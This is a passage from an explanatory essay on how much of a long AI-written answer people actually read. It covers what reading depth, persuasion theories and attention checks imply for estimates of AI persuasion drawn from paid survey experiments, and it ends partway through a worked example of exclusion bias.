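# How much of a long AI answer people read, and what that means for estimates of AI persuasion

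## Why reading depth matters for measuring AI persuasion

Research on AI persuasion studies how AI-written text changes people's opinions and behaviour. Most of it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of its estimates come from online survey experiments. Researchers pay participants to read a message from a model or chat with one, and record how their opinions change. Participants generally read what the model writes because they are paid to. People who use chatbots in everyday life may read a long answer closely, skim it, stop partway or ignore it, so estimates from these experiments may not apply to them.

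Suppose a model writes a 600-word answer arguing that a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, and two people get it on their screens. One is taking part in a study, will rate road charging before and after the text, and is paid only on reaching the last page. The other typed a question about road charging into a phone while waiting for a bus that may come at any moment, and won't be paid or asked anything afterwards.

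### The basic terms

Paid participants are studied under *forced exposure*, a design in which they must go through an assigned message or conversation to finish and be paid. "Forced" is a technical term, since participants consent and can quit, and some studies require little of them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, most of whom discussed politics with a language model. Participants earned a fixed fee after two turns, each made up of one participant message and one reply. The persuasive conversations still averaged seven turns and nine minutes.

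The person at the bus stop shows *voluntary engagement*, which is reading or conversing that a person starts, continues and ends by choice, without payment from a researcher. Political scientists have long worried about the gap between these two situations. Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, points out that experiments with assigned messages raise doubts about external validity (whether a result holds outside the study), because people can often avoid the content in real life.

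Paid studies also tend to include an *attention check*, a survey item with a known correct response that researchers use to find participants who are not reading. A typical one tells participants to tick "strongly disagree" on a particular row. A comprehension check tests whether participants have read and understood a study's set-up, commonly with a multiple-choice question after an explanatory paragraph. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents who let language models write their answers, used a check of this kind. Someone reading an AI answer at a bus stop faces neither check.

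*Reading depth* is the share of an answer's words that a person reads. *Skimming* is moving through a text faster than in normal reading, taking in some parts and skipping others. According to *Text Skimming* (Duggan and Payne, 2009), the skipped parts may be single words, paragraphs or whole pages. *Dwell time* is how long a text is on screen before the person moves on, including time spent not reading, such as looking up for the bus.

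### What a persuasion experiment compares

The *persuasion effect* is the average difference in later opinion between people whom researchers assign a persuasive message and a control group, usually in percentage points. The usual procedure starts with a rating. Participants say how far they agree with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, often through several similar statements that the researchers average. A computer then assigns each participant at random to the treatment group, which gets the persuasive text or chat, or to the control group, which does not. In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the control group also talked to a chatbot, but about a neutral, non-political subject. Afterwards everyone rates the policy again, and the estimate is a subtraction:

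persuasion effect = average later opinion in the treatment group − average later opinion in the control group

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the message arrives, both in their views and in how carefully they read. The control group is needed because ratings also change for reasons unrelated to the argument, such as people having second thoughts or using the scale a little differently the second time. Suppose both groups start at 45 on road charging, and the treatment group ends at 58 while the control group ends at 48. The treatment group rose by 13 points, but 3 of those would have come without the message, so the persuasion effect is 10 points.

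Participants who guess what the researcher is hoping for, and oblige, will mostly do so in the treatment group, so the subtraction may not remove this distortion. This is plausible when participants know the AI will try to persuade them. Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in a set of experiments on AI and voting did know this, and that it is unclear whether the effects would recur in real politics. However, Hackenburg and colleagues re-surveyed their 2026 participants five to ten months later and still found a small part of the effect. They argue, reasonably, that mere politeness or inattention would not last that long.

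A shift of 10 points on a 0–100 scale means that the average position is ten points further along the scale than it would have been without the message, not that the message converted 10% of people. Every participant might have moved ten points, a fifth of them might have moved fifty while the rest stayed put, or some might have moved sharply towards the policy while a few moved away from it. The average also doesn't show how many people crossed the midpoint. Someone who goes from 45 to 55 has changed sides, while someone who goes from 10 to 20 is still a firm opponent, but both add the same amount to the average shift. Recent estimates range from a couple of points on US presidential candidates, as Scientific American reported, to more than ten on British policy issues.

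The treatment-group average also includes everyone assigned to the message, including any who barely looked at it. This makes little difference when nearly all participants read the message.

### How long 600 words take

*How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled results from 190 studies with 18,573 participants and provides the best available estimate of normal reading speed. Adults reading English non-fiction silently average 238 words a minute, well below the 300 that textbooks had long repeated. At that speed, a 600-word answer takes about two and a half minutes to read, so someone who leaves after 30 seconds can have read about 120 words closely, or a fifth of the answer.

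Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words a minute. The average from the pooled studies probably slightly overstates how fast the general public reads, because the participants were all native speakers and mainly university students. One of the studies also tested people outside the university, who read 218 words a minute, compared with 248 for the students.

| Reading speed (words a minute) | Time for 600 words | Words read in 30 seconds | Share of the answer |
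|---|---|---|---|
| 175 (slow end for most adults) | 3 min 26 s | 88 | 15% |
| 218 (sample from outside the university) | 2 min 45 s | 109 | 18% |
| 238 (average) | 2 min 31 s | 119 | 20% |
| 300 (fast end for most adults) | 2 min | 150 | 25% |

Reading speed also depends on word length. Brysbaert corrects for this by multiplying 238 words a minute by 4.6 and dividing by the text's average number of letters per word. A passage averaging 5.4 letters per word, which is plausible for a policy argument full of words like "congestion" and "infrastructure", would be read at 203 words a minute, so 600 words would take almost three minutes. Reading on a screen takes about as long as reading on paper.

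A reader's purpose probably matters more than any of this. In one study that Brysbaert reviews, participants who expected questions about a passage, and knew they could not look back at it, slowed to 93 words a minute. A paid participant who expects a quiz might therefore spend over six minutes on the answer about road charging. Two equally able people can differ more than tenfold in the time they spend on the same text, just because they expect different things to happen afterwards.

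The 120-word figure is for a person who reads normally for 30 seconds and then stops. A person who reaches the end of the answer in the same time has skimmed it at 1,200 words a minute, and Brysbaert cites earlier work showing that speeds above 1,000 are impossible without severe loss of understanding. People may remember different things from skimming a whole answer than from reading part of it, even if both take the same time. Duggan and Payne gave 32 students magazine articles of about 3,000 words, with only enough time to read half. Students later recognised an article's important ideas better when they could skim all of it than when they had read one half straight through, but they did no better on minor details or on inferences from the text. In a second experiment, skimming had no advantage over reading the first or second half of every paragraph.

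Skimming may help somewhat with the main points, though the evidence is thin. In the same experiments, skimmers spent more time on earlier pages and on the beginnings of paragraphs. If the best argument for road charging is in the fifth paragraph, a skimmer may catch a phrase of it, and someone who stops reading after 30 seconds will not see it.

Dwell time gives only a rough upper limit on how much of an answer people read closely. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), participants spent an average of 80.7 seconds reviewing a language model's response before they opened the evaluation questions, or 55.0 seconds when the model had first asked them clarifying questions. At 238 words a minute, they could have closely read about 320 and 220 words in those times if they read without a break, but they might have read far less. Times also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 60.4 seconds around the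 longer average, so the average describes few individuals well.

In the 2026 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, paid participants had time to read everything the AI wrote and to type their own messages. The AI's replies averaged 294 words, about half the length of the answer in the example, and a typical conversation had six turns. That makes some 1,800 words from the AI, which take seven to eight minutes to read, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The bus-stop reader has only half a minute, and a single one of those replies would take 74 seconds to read.

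### From the screen to a changed opinion

Discussions of AI influence often fail to distinguish between seeing an answer, reading it, understanding it and being persuaded by it, though each can happen without the next.

People may leave much of an AI answer unread, even when they have a task that requires looking at it. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked the reading of annotators who compared AI responses and chose the better one. On average, they covered about 55% of the responses, and they skipped more words towards the end. Forced exposure guarantees that an answer appears in front of participants and encourages them to read it, but it would be a mistake to assume a reading depth of 100%, even in paid studies.

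Reading does not guarantee understanding. Duggan and Payne recount experiments from 1982 in which participants read short texts at different speeds and then judged whether statements matched the texts. Accuracy fell as speed rose, about equally for important points, minor points and inferences. A person may look at every sentence about traffic revenue and still be unable to say where the money would go.

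A reader who fully understands the case for road charging may still not change their mind, either because they reject the case or because they already agreed with it.

A person might also glance at a long, orderly answer full of figures, conclude that the case must be strong, and shift their opinion without following any of the arguments. Psychologists call surface features like these *heuristic cues*. Seeing the answer would then be almost enough to persuade the person, and the sequence of four events would not describe what happened.

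Different measurements capture different steps between seeing an AI answer and being persuaded by it. Dwell time, counted from when a person first sees the answer, is indirect evidence of reading. A comprehension question tests whether the person understood the passage it asks about. A persuasion experiment randomly assigns who sees the answer and measures how their views change, but it usually doesn't record how much they read or understood. That design works well for learning whether the message persuaded the people in the study. It becomes a problem when someone applies the estimate to people who will read much less.

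### The question of transfer

The researchers who produce the estimates acknowledge this limitation. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far people would voluntarily sustain demanding political discussions with an AI outside a survey. In their 2026 study, they described the conditions that made AI most persuasive as demanding to reproduce outside paid surveys. They did not quantify either remark. Anyone assessing the risk would need to estimate how an effect measured when nearly everyone read the answer changes when many people do not.

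Scaling the effect down by reading depth assumes that every part of the answer is equally persuasive, which is uncertain. Under that assumption, if the answer about road charging shifts paid participants by 10 points and the bus-stop reader gets through a fifth of it, the expected shift would be 2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that conversations containing more fact-checkable claims persuaded more, but their data could not separate several explanations. Each further claim may add a little persuasion, more claims may make it more likely that a person encounters the one argument that works on them, or the sheer number of claims may serve as a heuristic cue. Stopping early would affect persuasion differently in each case, and might barely reduce it if people are responding to the number of claims.

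The calculation also assumes that people who would stop reading early respond to what they read in the same way as people who would continue. In six survey experiments in China, Shen found that a pro-government news article was more persuasive to participants who would have avoided it, given the choice, than to those who would have picked it. This result may not transfer to chatbots, since a state news article is very different from an answer to a person's own question. But people who stop early could be easier or harder to persuade than those who continue, so evidence is needed to establish the direction of the error as well as its size.

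## What theories of persuasion predict for people who read only part of a message

By the late 1950s, laboratory experiments tended to show that one message could change many people's opinions, while surveys of the public tended to find much smaller changes. In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change*, Hovland (1959) argued that both results could be correct because the experiments, unlike the surveys, studied captive audiences.

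Students in a classroom experiment have to sit through the whole message, whereas newspaper readers can stop at any point. Outside the laboratory, people also choose what they read, and they tend to choose messages they already agree with, which leaves little opinion to change. Experimenters pick issues on which a single message might change people's minds, while surveys often ask about issues on which people have held firm views for years.

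Only the captive audience concerns reading depth. If a survey experiment on road charging finds a large effect and a field study on abortion finds almost none, some of the gap comes from the choice of issue, so attributing all of it to skimming would overcorrect for reading depth. Self-selection may also work differently with chatbots. A person who buys a partisan newspaper knows which side it will take, but a person who asks a chatbot about road charging may not, although the wording of the question can steer the answer. Shen found in China that a pro-government article moved people who would have avoided it more than those who would have picked it, which fits Hovland's account of newspapers well but is a less certain guide to answers that people have asked for.

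### Receiving a message and accepting it

In the 1960s the social psychologist William McGuire divided persuasion into a chain of steps. A person has to attend to a message, comprehend it and then yield to it, meaning accept its conclusion. Each step has a probability that depends on the person having completed the one before, and the chance of persuasion is the product:

P(persuasion) = P(attends) × P(comprehends, having attended) × P(yields, having comprehended)

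The product can't exceed its smallest factor, so an argument that would convince half of the people who understood it will convince few readers if few get far enough to understand it. The same trait can also make one step more likely and another less likely. Intelligence, for instance, helps a person follow an argument but also helps them find its flaws. McGuire concluded that people with a moderate level of such a trait are often the easiest to persuade.

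Zaller (1992), in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, gave a similar account of politics. People first receive a political message, meaning they encounter and understand it, and then accept or reject it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they also know enough to recognise and reject those that conflict with their values. People who ignore politics would accept more of what they received, but they receive very little. A message that goes against people's leanings may therefore most influence those who pay moderate attention to politics.

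The invented numbers below show how this could work for the 600-word answer on road charging, with three equal-sized groups of readers who all start out mildly opposed.

| Reader | Attends | Comprehends | Yields | Changes opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 9% |
| Moderately attentive | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Most attentive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 9% |

Only 9% of casual readers change their minds, because they often don't take in the message. The share is the same among the most attentive readers, who take it in but are seldom persuaded. If a researcher paid everyone to read, and this raised each person's chance of attending to 0.95 without changing anything else, the most attentive readers would stay at 9%. The moderately attentive would go from 22% to 30%, and the casual readers from 9% to more than 28%. The overall share who change their minds would rise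 from 13% to 23%, with about 70% of the increase coming from the casual readers.

The best theoretical reason to expect forced exposure to inflate estimates of persuasion is probably that paying people to read gets their attention without giving them knowledge of the subject. In everyday life, attentive people are often knowledgeable too, which makes them harder to persuade. A paid study can therefore create readers who are scarce outside it, who read a political argument to the end but have few ready objections. It is uncertain how scarce such readers are among people who ask chatbots political questions, since asking already shows some interest.

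Zaller added a step in which people answer a survey question from whatever considerations are at the top of their minds. A participant who rates road charging a minute after reading about it has the argument fresh in mind, but the bus-stop reader may not have to form a view until a referendum months later.

One weakness of the chain is that it treats understanding the argument as necessary for persuasion, a requirement that later theories dropped. The chain therefore predicts that partial attention can only reduce persuasion, unless people who pay less attention are also more willing to yield.

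### Arguments and cues

The best known of these later theories is the elaboration likelihood model. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) sets it out in seven postulates. Elaboration means thinking carefully about the arguments: a person relates each one to what they already know and judges whether it is sound. People elaborate more when they are motivated, for example because the issue affects them, and when they are able to, which depends on background knowledge and freedom from distraction. The bus-stop reader has little motivation or ability, so the model predicts little elaboration.

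Attitudes can change at either end of this scale. People who take what Petty and Cacioppo call the central route weigh the arguments, and become more favourable if the arguments prompt mostly favourable thoughts. People who take the peripheral route hardly weigh the arguments and rely on a cue, such as an expert source or the number of arguments. Their example is a speech by the US Treasury Secretary in favour of a tax reform. One listener goes to the library and recalculates their own taxes under the new rules, while another supports the reform because the speaker seems credible.

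Petty and Cacioppo give understanding and remembering a message a smaller role than they have in McGuire's chain. They treat both as background conditions, and a person's own thoughts about the issue as the immediate cause of central-route change. They compare a person on the peripheral route to a student who hasn't revised for a multiple-choice exam. The student may understand every question and still choose an answer because "c" has already come up twice.

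Chaiken (1980) similarly distinguished systematic processing, in which people examine a message's content, from heuristic processing, in which they use simple rules to decide whether to accept its conclusion. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn one such rule, that length implies strength, if they have often found strong cases to be longer and more detailed. Long messages would then persuade them more than short ones, regardless of their content.

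Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with an invented cigarette advertisement that lists twenty reasons to buy the brand. Older smokers might check the list for facts about tar. Teenagers who don't smoke might briefly think better of the brand just because it seems to have so many arguments in its favor. Many chatbot answers resemble that advertisement because they have headings and numbered points. Someone who skims one and takes in almost none of the reasoning can still get the full cue, the number of points, in a couple of seconds.

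### The experiment with three or nine arguments

Petty and Cacioppo tested this idea in a 1984 experiment. Undergraduates read an editorial in favour of requiring final-year students to pass a comprehensive exam to graduate. According to the Rotman School of Management, the researchers varied whether the editorial gave three arguments or nine, whether those arguments were strong or weak, and how involved the readers were.

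*特集論拠の質と数は区別しよう* ("Let's distinguish the quality and number of arguments"), a Japanese-language explainer, describes the procedure in more detail. To make some readers feel involved, the researchers told them that the exam would start the following year. They told the others that it would start in ten years, long after they had left. The researchers chose the strong and weak arguments through pilot testing and matched the two sets on other qualities, such as how hard they were to understand. One strong argument, quoted in *Top 10 reasons*, was that a national accrediting board would give the university its highest rating if it adopted the exam. After reading, the students rated the proposal on four nine-point scales, such as good to bad and wise to foolish, and then listed the thoughts they had had.

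Students with nothing at stake responded to the number of arguments and not to their quality, so nine persuaded them more than three even when all nine were weak. Students who expected to take the exam responded to quality, so adding arguments persuaded them more when the arguments were strong and less when they were weak, presumably because nine weak arguments give a careful reader more to object to than three.

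If skimmers resemble the uninvolved students, a long answer full of weak points could persuade them more than it persuades people who read it properly. Cutting the estimate in proportion to reading depth would then move it in the wrong direction. But the experiment varied how much students cared about the topic, not how much of the text they read. The students were also research participants with the editorial in front of them, whereas someone who leaves an answer after the first screen may not know how long it is.

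The weak arguments were also unusually poor. *Top 10 reasons* points out that this line of work compared strong arguments with specious ones, never with merely decent ones. A chatbot's eighth point in favour of road charging is more likely to be decent than absurd, so AI answers may backfire among careful readers less often than the experiment suggests.

The number of arguments has not always worked as a cue. In Chaiken's 1980 experiments, it did not affect readers with low involvement, who responded to how likeable the communicator was. Involved readers changed their opinions more when there were more arguments. This finding and the 1984 result could both hold if inattentive people use whichever cue stands out, and a likeable person stands out more than the number of arguments. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* again compared nine arguments with three,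 and made students feel involved by letting them vote on the questions for their own final exam. It found no significant effects. Its arguments were of moderate quality, which may be closer to what a chatbot produces.

A long list can also put people off. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) reports that giving many arguments makes a communicator seem more expert but also more intent on persuading. Seeming intent on persuading may make people suspicious, particularly if they only wanted information. The number of arguments is therefore a plausible cue for skimmers, but there is too little evidence to assume that its effect has a fixed size, or even that it will have one.

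The evidence for cues as a group is somewhat broader. *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) found a similar split when the source's expertise was varied. Argument quality influenced students for whom the issue was personally relevant, and the source's expertise influenced the others. A chatbot's reputation could similarly influence a user who trusts it and glances only at its conclusion.

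### Distraction and counterargument

In 1976 Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested a different kind of partial attention by having students listen to a persuasive message while keeping track of Xs that flashed on a screen. They varied how demanding the tracking was. Some students heard strong arguments that were hard to rebut, and others heard weak arguments that were easy to rebut. As the distraction increased, the strong message persuaded less and the weak message persuaded more.

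The researchers proposed that distraction disrupts whatever thoughts a person would otherwise have had. The flashing Xs would interrupt a listener's objections to a weak argument or approving thoughts about a strong one. Chaiken cites the experiment as evidence that distraction can raise persuasion by interfering with critical evaluation.

This only works if people still receive the message. The distracted students heard every argument, though they thought less about each one. Someone who reads an AI answer with the television on is in a similar position, and so, more loosely, is a skimmer who catches the claims without pausing over them. McGuire's chain better fits someone who closes the answer after two paragraphs, because they never see the remaining arguments and so can't be persuaded by failing to rebut them.

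Together, the theories and experiments imply that partial attention can reduce persuasion, increase it or leave it about the same, depending on how good the arguments are and which cues people still see.

| The AI's answer | A close reader | A skimmer who sees the layout and main claims | Likely result of skimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments in plain, unbroken text | Thinks mostly favourable thoughts | Misses most of the reasoning and has little else to go on | Less persuasion |
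| Strong arguments under many clear headings | Thinks mostly favourable thoughts | Misses the reasoning but notices how many points there are | Slightly less, or about the same |
| Weak arguments under many clear headings | Thinks of objections | Notices how many points there are and raises few objections | More persuasion |

The first two rows probably describe current AI answers better than the third. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, paid participants with ample time to read and reply moved towards the AI's position. That would be hard to explain if close reading had mostly produced objections. For most such answers, less attention should therefore mean less persuasion, though visible cues should make up some of the loss. The third row is more relevant to answers that look well supported but rest on claims a careful reader would recognise as false.

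The elaboration likelihood model also implies that the skimmer's change of opinion will be less durable. According to its last postulate, attitudes formed by weighing arguments last longer, predict behaviour better and stand up better to opposing arguments than attitudes based mainly on cues. Two people, one who read an answer about road charging and one who only counted its headings, could therefore give the policy the same rating straight afterwards but differ considerably a month later. A study that measures opinions only immediately after the message would miss this difference.

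Petty and Cacioppo acknowledged how much laboratory work differs from ordinary life. Researchers testing a theory can choose topics with strong arguments, even invented ones, and settings in which people are likely to pay attention. In the "real world", they wrote, the basic difficulty is often getting people to pay attention to a message and think about it at all.

### Disputes over the two routes

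Researchers have disputed several parts of this account, and some of the disputes affect what it implies for skimmers.

One problem is how the model defines a strong argument. As the marketing scholar Areni explains, an argument counts as strong if it drew mainly favourable thoughts from people in pilot tests. This works for running experiments, but it makes the central prediction somewhat circular, because the arguments that please careful readers are the ones researchers had already selected for pleasing readers. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) examined what distinguishes the strong arguments in Petty and Cacioppo's materials from the weak ones. For AI answers, the practical difficulty is that nobody can tell which row of the table a new answer belongs in without showing it to attentive readers and recording what they think.

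Researchers also disagree about whether people switch between weighing arguments and responding to cues. Stiff's dissertation, *Cognitive Processing of Persuasive Message Cues*, pooled earlier studies and favored a model by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman in which a person's mental capacity expands as a task demands more. This extra capacity might let a person weigh some arguments and respond to cues at the same time. Petty and Cacioppo's account is consistent with this, since they say only that cues become relatively more important as scrutiny falls. A typical reader of a chatbot answer may well do both, by reading the opening paragraph properly and judging the rest by its appearance.

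Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, rejected the idea of two routes. In their view, a cue and an argument are both evidence for a conclusion. "An expert supports this" and "this would cut traffic by a fifth" each give a person a reason to agree, if the person accepts the premise behind it. They argued that the two looked different in earlier experiments because the cues were generally short and simple and the arguments long and complicated, so inattentive people used the cues, which were easier to process.

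If persuasion depends on how easy information is to process, a short, plain argument at the top of an answer could persuade a skimmer by its content, and the skimmer could miss a subtle cue lower down. The position of an argument may matter as much as its quality. Krugman (1965), writing about how people learn from advertising, quotes Hovland's finding that the order of a presentation influences opinions more among people with little desire to understand the subject. The skimmers in Duggan and Payne's experiments spent more time on early pages and on the beginnings of paragraphs. Skimming might therefore do little to reduce the persuasive effect of an answer that opens with its best argument in one clear sentence, but it could remove nearly all the effect of an answer that builds towards its best argument.

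### A test with AI conversations

Language models have made these ideas easier to test, because a model can deliver much the same arguments as a single message or as a conversation. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two online survey experiments in the US in May 2024, one about immigration with 1,862 people and one about politics in school classrooms with 1,819. OpenAI's GPT-4 tried to move each participant away from their starting opinion.

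The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four persuasive treatments or to a control group that read or chatted about board games. Some participants read a single generic message, and others read a single message that the model had tailored to their background and politics. A third group had a six-turn conversation in which the model argued its case directly. The rest had a six-turn "motivational interview", a counselling technique in which the model introduced no new arguments and asked questions to help people find their own reasons to change. Participants in both kinds of conversation had to complete all six turns before moving on. The researchers expected that having to reply would make people think harder about the issue. They therefore predicted that both kinds of conversation would persuade more than either kind of single message, and that the motivational interview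 would persuade most.

The direct conversation did no better than the generic message. The treatments generally shifted opinions by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points relative to the control group. The motivational interview was often the weakest treatment, and it had no significant effect on immigration. The experiments were large enough to detect differences between treatments of about 1.5 to 2 points, so a smaller advantage for conversation remains possible. The researchers also had a model summarise the main argument each participant received. The summaries were similar across treatments, so the experiments mostly compared ways of engaging people with the same case.

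Argyle and colleagues conclude that the established theories may need to be revised or even replaced, but they sensibly warn against reading too much into their results. The elaboration likelihood model does not predict that more thought always means more persuasion, because more thought also produces more objections, and every participant with a settled view was hearing the opposite one. The model's most distinctive prediction concerns the strength of the arguments, which the experiments did not vary. The researchers also did not show that people in the conversations had thought harder than people who read a message. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the effects of elaboration may depend on a person's own motivation, which six compulsory turns of conversation might not create.

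The experiments compare people who read a message with people who also had to discuss the issue, and they suggest that the extra engagement adds little. They don't show what happens when people engage less than a paid reader who has just answered an attention-check question. Some participants spent only seconds on the treatment, too little time to read more than a few sentences, but the published averages combine them with everyone else. Argyle and colleagues think the effects might shrink in everyday settings, where there are more distractions. The theories mostly support that expectation for strong arguments, but measuring the drop would take an experiment that randomly varied how much of the same answer people read.

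## What attention checks select for in paid online samples

Researchers running online surveys can't see whether participants read a message, so they use attention checks instead. They often exclude people who fail these checks, so a published persuasion effect may describe only those who passed. How closely those people resemble ordinary chatbot users depends on what the checks detect and whether they come before or after the message.

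### The main kinds of check

Researchers commonly use six kinds of attention check. The items below are illustrative, and some are written for a hypothetical study that uses the 600-word answer on road charging.

| Check | Sample item | Whom it catches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item | "For this row, please choose 'somewhat agree'." | People who click without reading the rows | People who read short questions but skim long texts |
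| Instructional manipulation check | A paragraph above a list of sports tells participants to click the title and ignore the list | People who skip instructions | People who have met the trick before |
| Factual question about the message | "According to the text, what would the city spend the money on?" | People who missed that point | People who guessed, or read only that paragraph |
| Writing screener | "Describe in two sentences what you have just read." | People who write nothing relevant | People who copy phrases or ask a chatbot |
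| Minimum page time | The "next" button appears after 30 seconds | People who would click straight through | People who wait without reading |
| Response-time cut-off | Researchers remove anyone who averages under five seconds a question | The very fastest clickers | People who read a little of each page |

None of these measures how thoroughly a person reads a whole answer. Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009) introduced the second device in the table in *Instructional manipulation checks*. They also describe a shorter version, with two sentences of instructions to click a small blue circle and leave the rating scale alone. Those 27 words take about seven seconds to read at 238 words a minute, compared with two and a half minutes for the road-charging answer. A person who clicks the circle has read the instructions, but may still skim a 600-word argument a few minutes later.

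Some people also pass by luck. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale has a 1 in 5 chance of passing one instructed-response item and a 1 in 125 chance of passing three. According to Kung et al. (2018), these items have generally been very successful at screening out careless respondents and so protecting the validity of questionnaire scales. Those scales consist of short statements, so the check closely resembles the task, but it has much less in common with reading a long argument.

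Researchers can time the page that shows the answer, but a timer measures only how long the page stays open. A 30-second minimum leaves time to read about a fifth of the answer, and locking the page for the two and a half minutes it takes to read the whole answer wouldn't stop participants from looking at their phones. Cut-offs also tend to be lenient. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) removed participants who averaged less than five seconds a question. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words.

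Factual questions come closest to testing whether a person took in the message, but a wrong answer doesn't always mean inattention. In one survey experiment, participants read about the effectiveness of nuclear and conventional strikes and were then asked whether nuclear weapons were equally, moderately or much more effective. Aronow, Baron and Pinson (2019) repeated the experiment in *A Note on Dropping Experimental Subjects who Fail a Manipulation Check*. Some of the participants who failed the check had probably read the article. It gave the effectiveness of nuclear weapons as 90% and of conventional ones as 70%, and these participants judged the gap to be large, while the original researchers had classed it as moderate.

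Written answers contain more information than a pass or a fail. *Text-as-data approach for using open-ended responses as manipulation checks* turns them into a continuous measure of attention, which could help distinguish participants who remember a phrase from those who can summarise the argument. However, participants can now have a chatbot write their answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, cites a 2024 finding that 34.3% of a sample of paid participants recruited through the platform Prolific reported using AI to answer open-ended questions.

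### How many people fail, and who they are

Failure rates vary several-fold with the item and the setting.

| Sample | Check | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| 336 Stanford students considering a psychology major or minor | Hidden instruction, on paper | 17.5% |
| 87 students with no such plans | Same | 28.7% |
| 57 students with no such plans, supervised | Same | 14.0% |
| 213 participants at New York University | Hidden instruction, after the tasks | 46% |
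| 144 participants at New York University | Hidden instruction, before the tasks | 35% |
| More than 1,000 undergraduates | Blue circle | About 7% |
| Mechanical Turk workers in two versions of the nuclear weapons experiment | Factual question about the article | 6.4% and 7.5% |
| 140 psychology undergraduates in the study of AI advice | At least one of three easy questions | 10% |

These figures can't be used to rank the platforms because the items and incentives differ too much. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, had a chance to win $100 for answering correctly. Aronow and colleagues also cite evidence that these workers tend to be more attentive than representative samples, so the failure rate could be higher among the general public.

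The first three rows are more informative because everyone in them saw nearly the same item. Among students with no plans to study psychology, supervision roughly halved the failure rate. Attention evidently depends a good deal on the situation, so someone who reads carefully for a researcher may not read as carefully at a bus stop.

Oppenheimer and colleagues found no reliable differences in age or gender between people who passed attention checks and people who failed them, but their participants came from universities. In broader samples, younger and less educated people tend to fail more often, while party and ideology make no consistent difference. Excluding people who fail may therefore leave a sample that is somewhat older and better educated than the one recruited.

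In the New York sample of 213, people who failed attention screening scored far lower on need for cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking (an average of 14.7, against 25.2 for those who passed). This difference could affect persuasion directly, because Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on such a questionnaire were the best at resisting persuasion by an adviser. If screening favours these people, a screened sample might be harder to persuade than the public, and its estimate of the persuasion effect would be too low.

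The difference in need for cognition may not be real, though. People who failed the check also gave less consistent answers to the questionnaire, agreeing with statements that contradicted each other, which suggests they weren't reading it properly. When Oppenheimer and colleagues made a second group repeat the check until they passed, the difference disappeared. The people who had failed at first still reported being less motivated.

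### What screening gains

The same two experiments provide a good case for screening. In the first, 213 people imagined being on a hot beach while a friend offered to fetch them a soda, and said how much they would pay. Half read that the soda came from a fancy resort, and the other half read that it came from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more when the seller is a resort.

Across the whole sample, the seller made no significant difference to what people offered. People who passed the check offered an average of $3.04 when the seller was the resort and $2.05 when it was the store. Those who failed offered $2.43 and $3.05. The difference between those two is the reverse of what was expected, but it could easily be chance. Their answers had about seven and a half times the variance of the others', enough to hide the effect in the full sample.

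The difference between the two groups' responses was not statistically significant, which weakens the contrast. The second experiment is more convincing. In it, the check came first, and the 50 people out of 144 who failed had to repeat it until they passed. Most needed one more attempt, and one person needed five in total. These people then offered $3.23 for the resort soda and $2.13 for the store soda, a gap similar to the one among people who passed the first time. They appear to have responded normally once they read the instructions.

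Screening makes sense if a researcher wants to know how an argument affects people who read it, because including non-readers raises recruitment costs and makes a real effect easier to miss. If the road-charging answer moves readers by 10 points and non-readers by nothing, and 30% of participants don't read it, the average effect in the full sample is 7 points. The number of participants needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a study that needs 1,000 readers must recruit about 1,430 people if it screens out non-readers and 2,040 if it keeps them.

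Aronow and colleagues describe a proposal by Berinsky, Margolis and Sances (2014) to measure attention on a continuum and report results at each level. A newer method, the mock vignette, is a short neutral passage that every participant reads before the experiment, followed by factual questions about it. Researchers have placed mock vignettes before replications of published experiments on subjects such as student loans and welfare, with samples from Mechanical Turk, Qualtrics, Lucid and NORC. Treatment effects were consistently stronger among people who answered the questions correctly. Most of the passages were about 140 words long, nearly a quarter of the length of the road-charging answer, so they test reading more realistically than an instruction to click a circle does.

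The size of the gap between attentive and inattentive people is less clear for AI answers. The two soda scenarios differed by only a few words, so a participant who missed them in effect received no treatment. Someone who skims a long answer still picks up some of its claims, and perhaps a heuristic cue such as the number of headings, so they could fail a factual question about the answer and still have been influenced by it.

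### Why dropping people afterwards can bias the estimate

If researchers remove people on the basis of something the message could have affected, the treatment and control groups may no longer be alike.

Suppose the road-charging answer has no effect on opinions. The treatment and control groups each contain 60 undecided people, who rate the policy at 50, and 40 opponents, who rate it at 20, so both groups average 38. The treatment group gets the answer, the control group gets a neutral text, and everyone then answers a factual question about what they read. In the treatment group, 30 opponents get annoyed, stop reading and answer the question wrongly.

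| Group | Undecided people kept | Opponents kept | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either group, with everyone kept | 60 | 40 | 38.0 |
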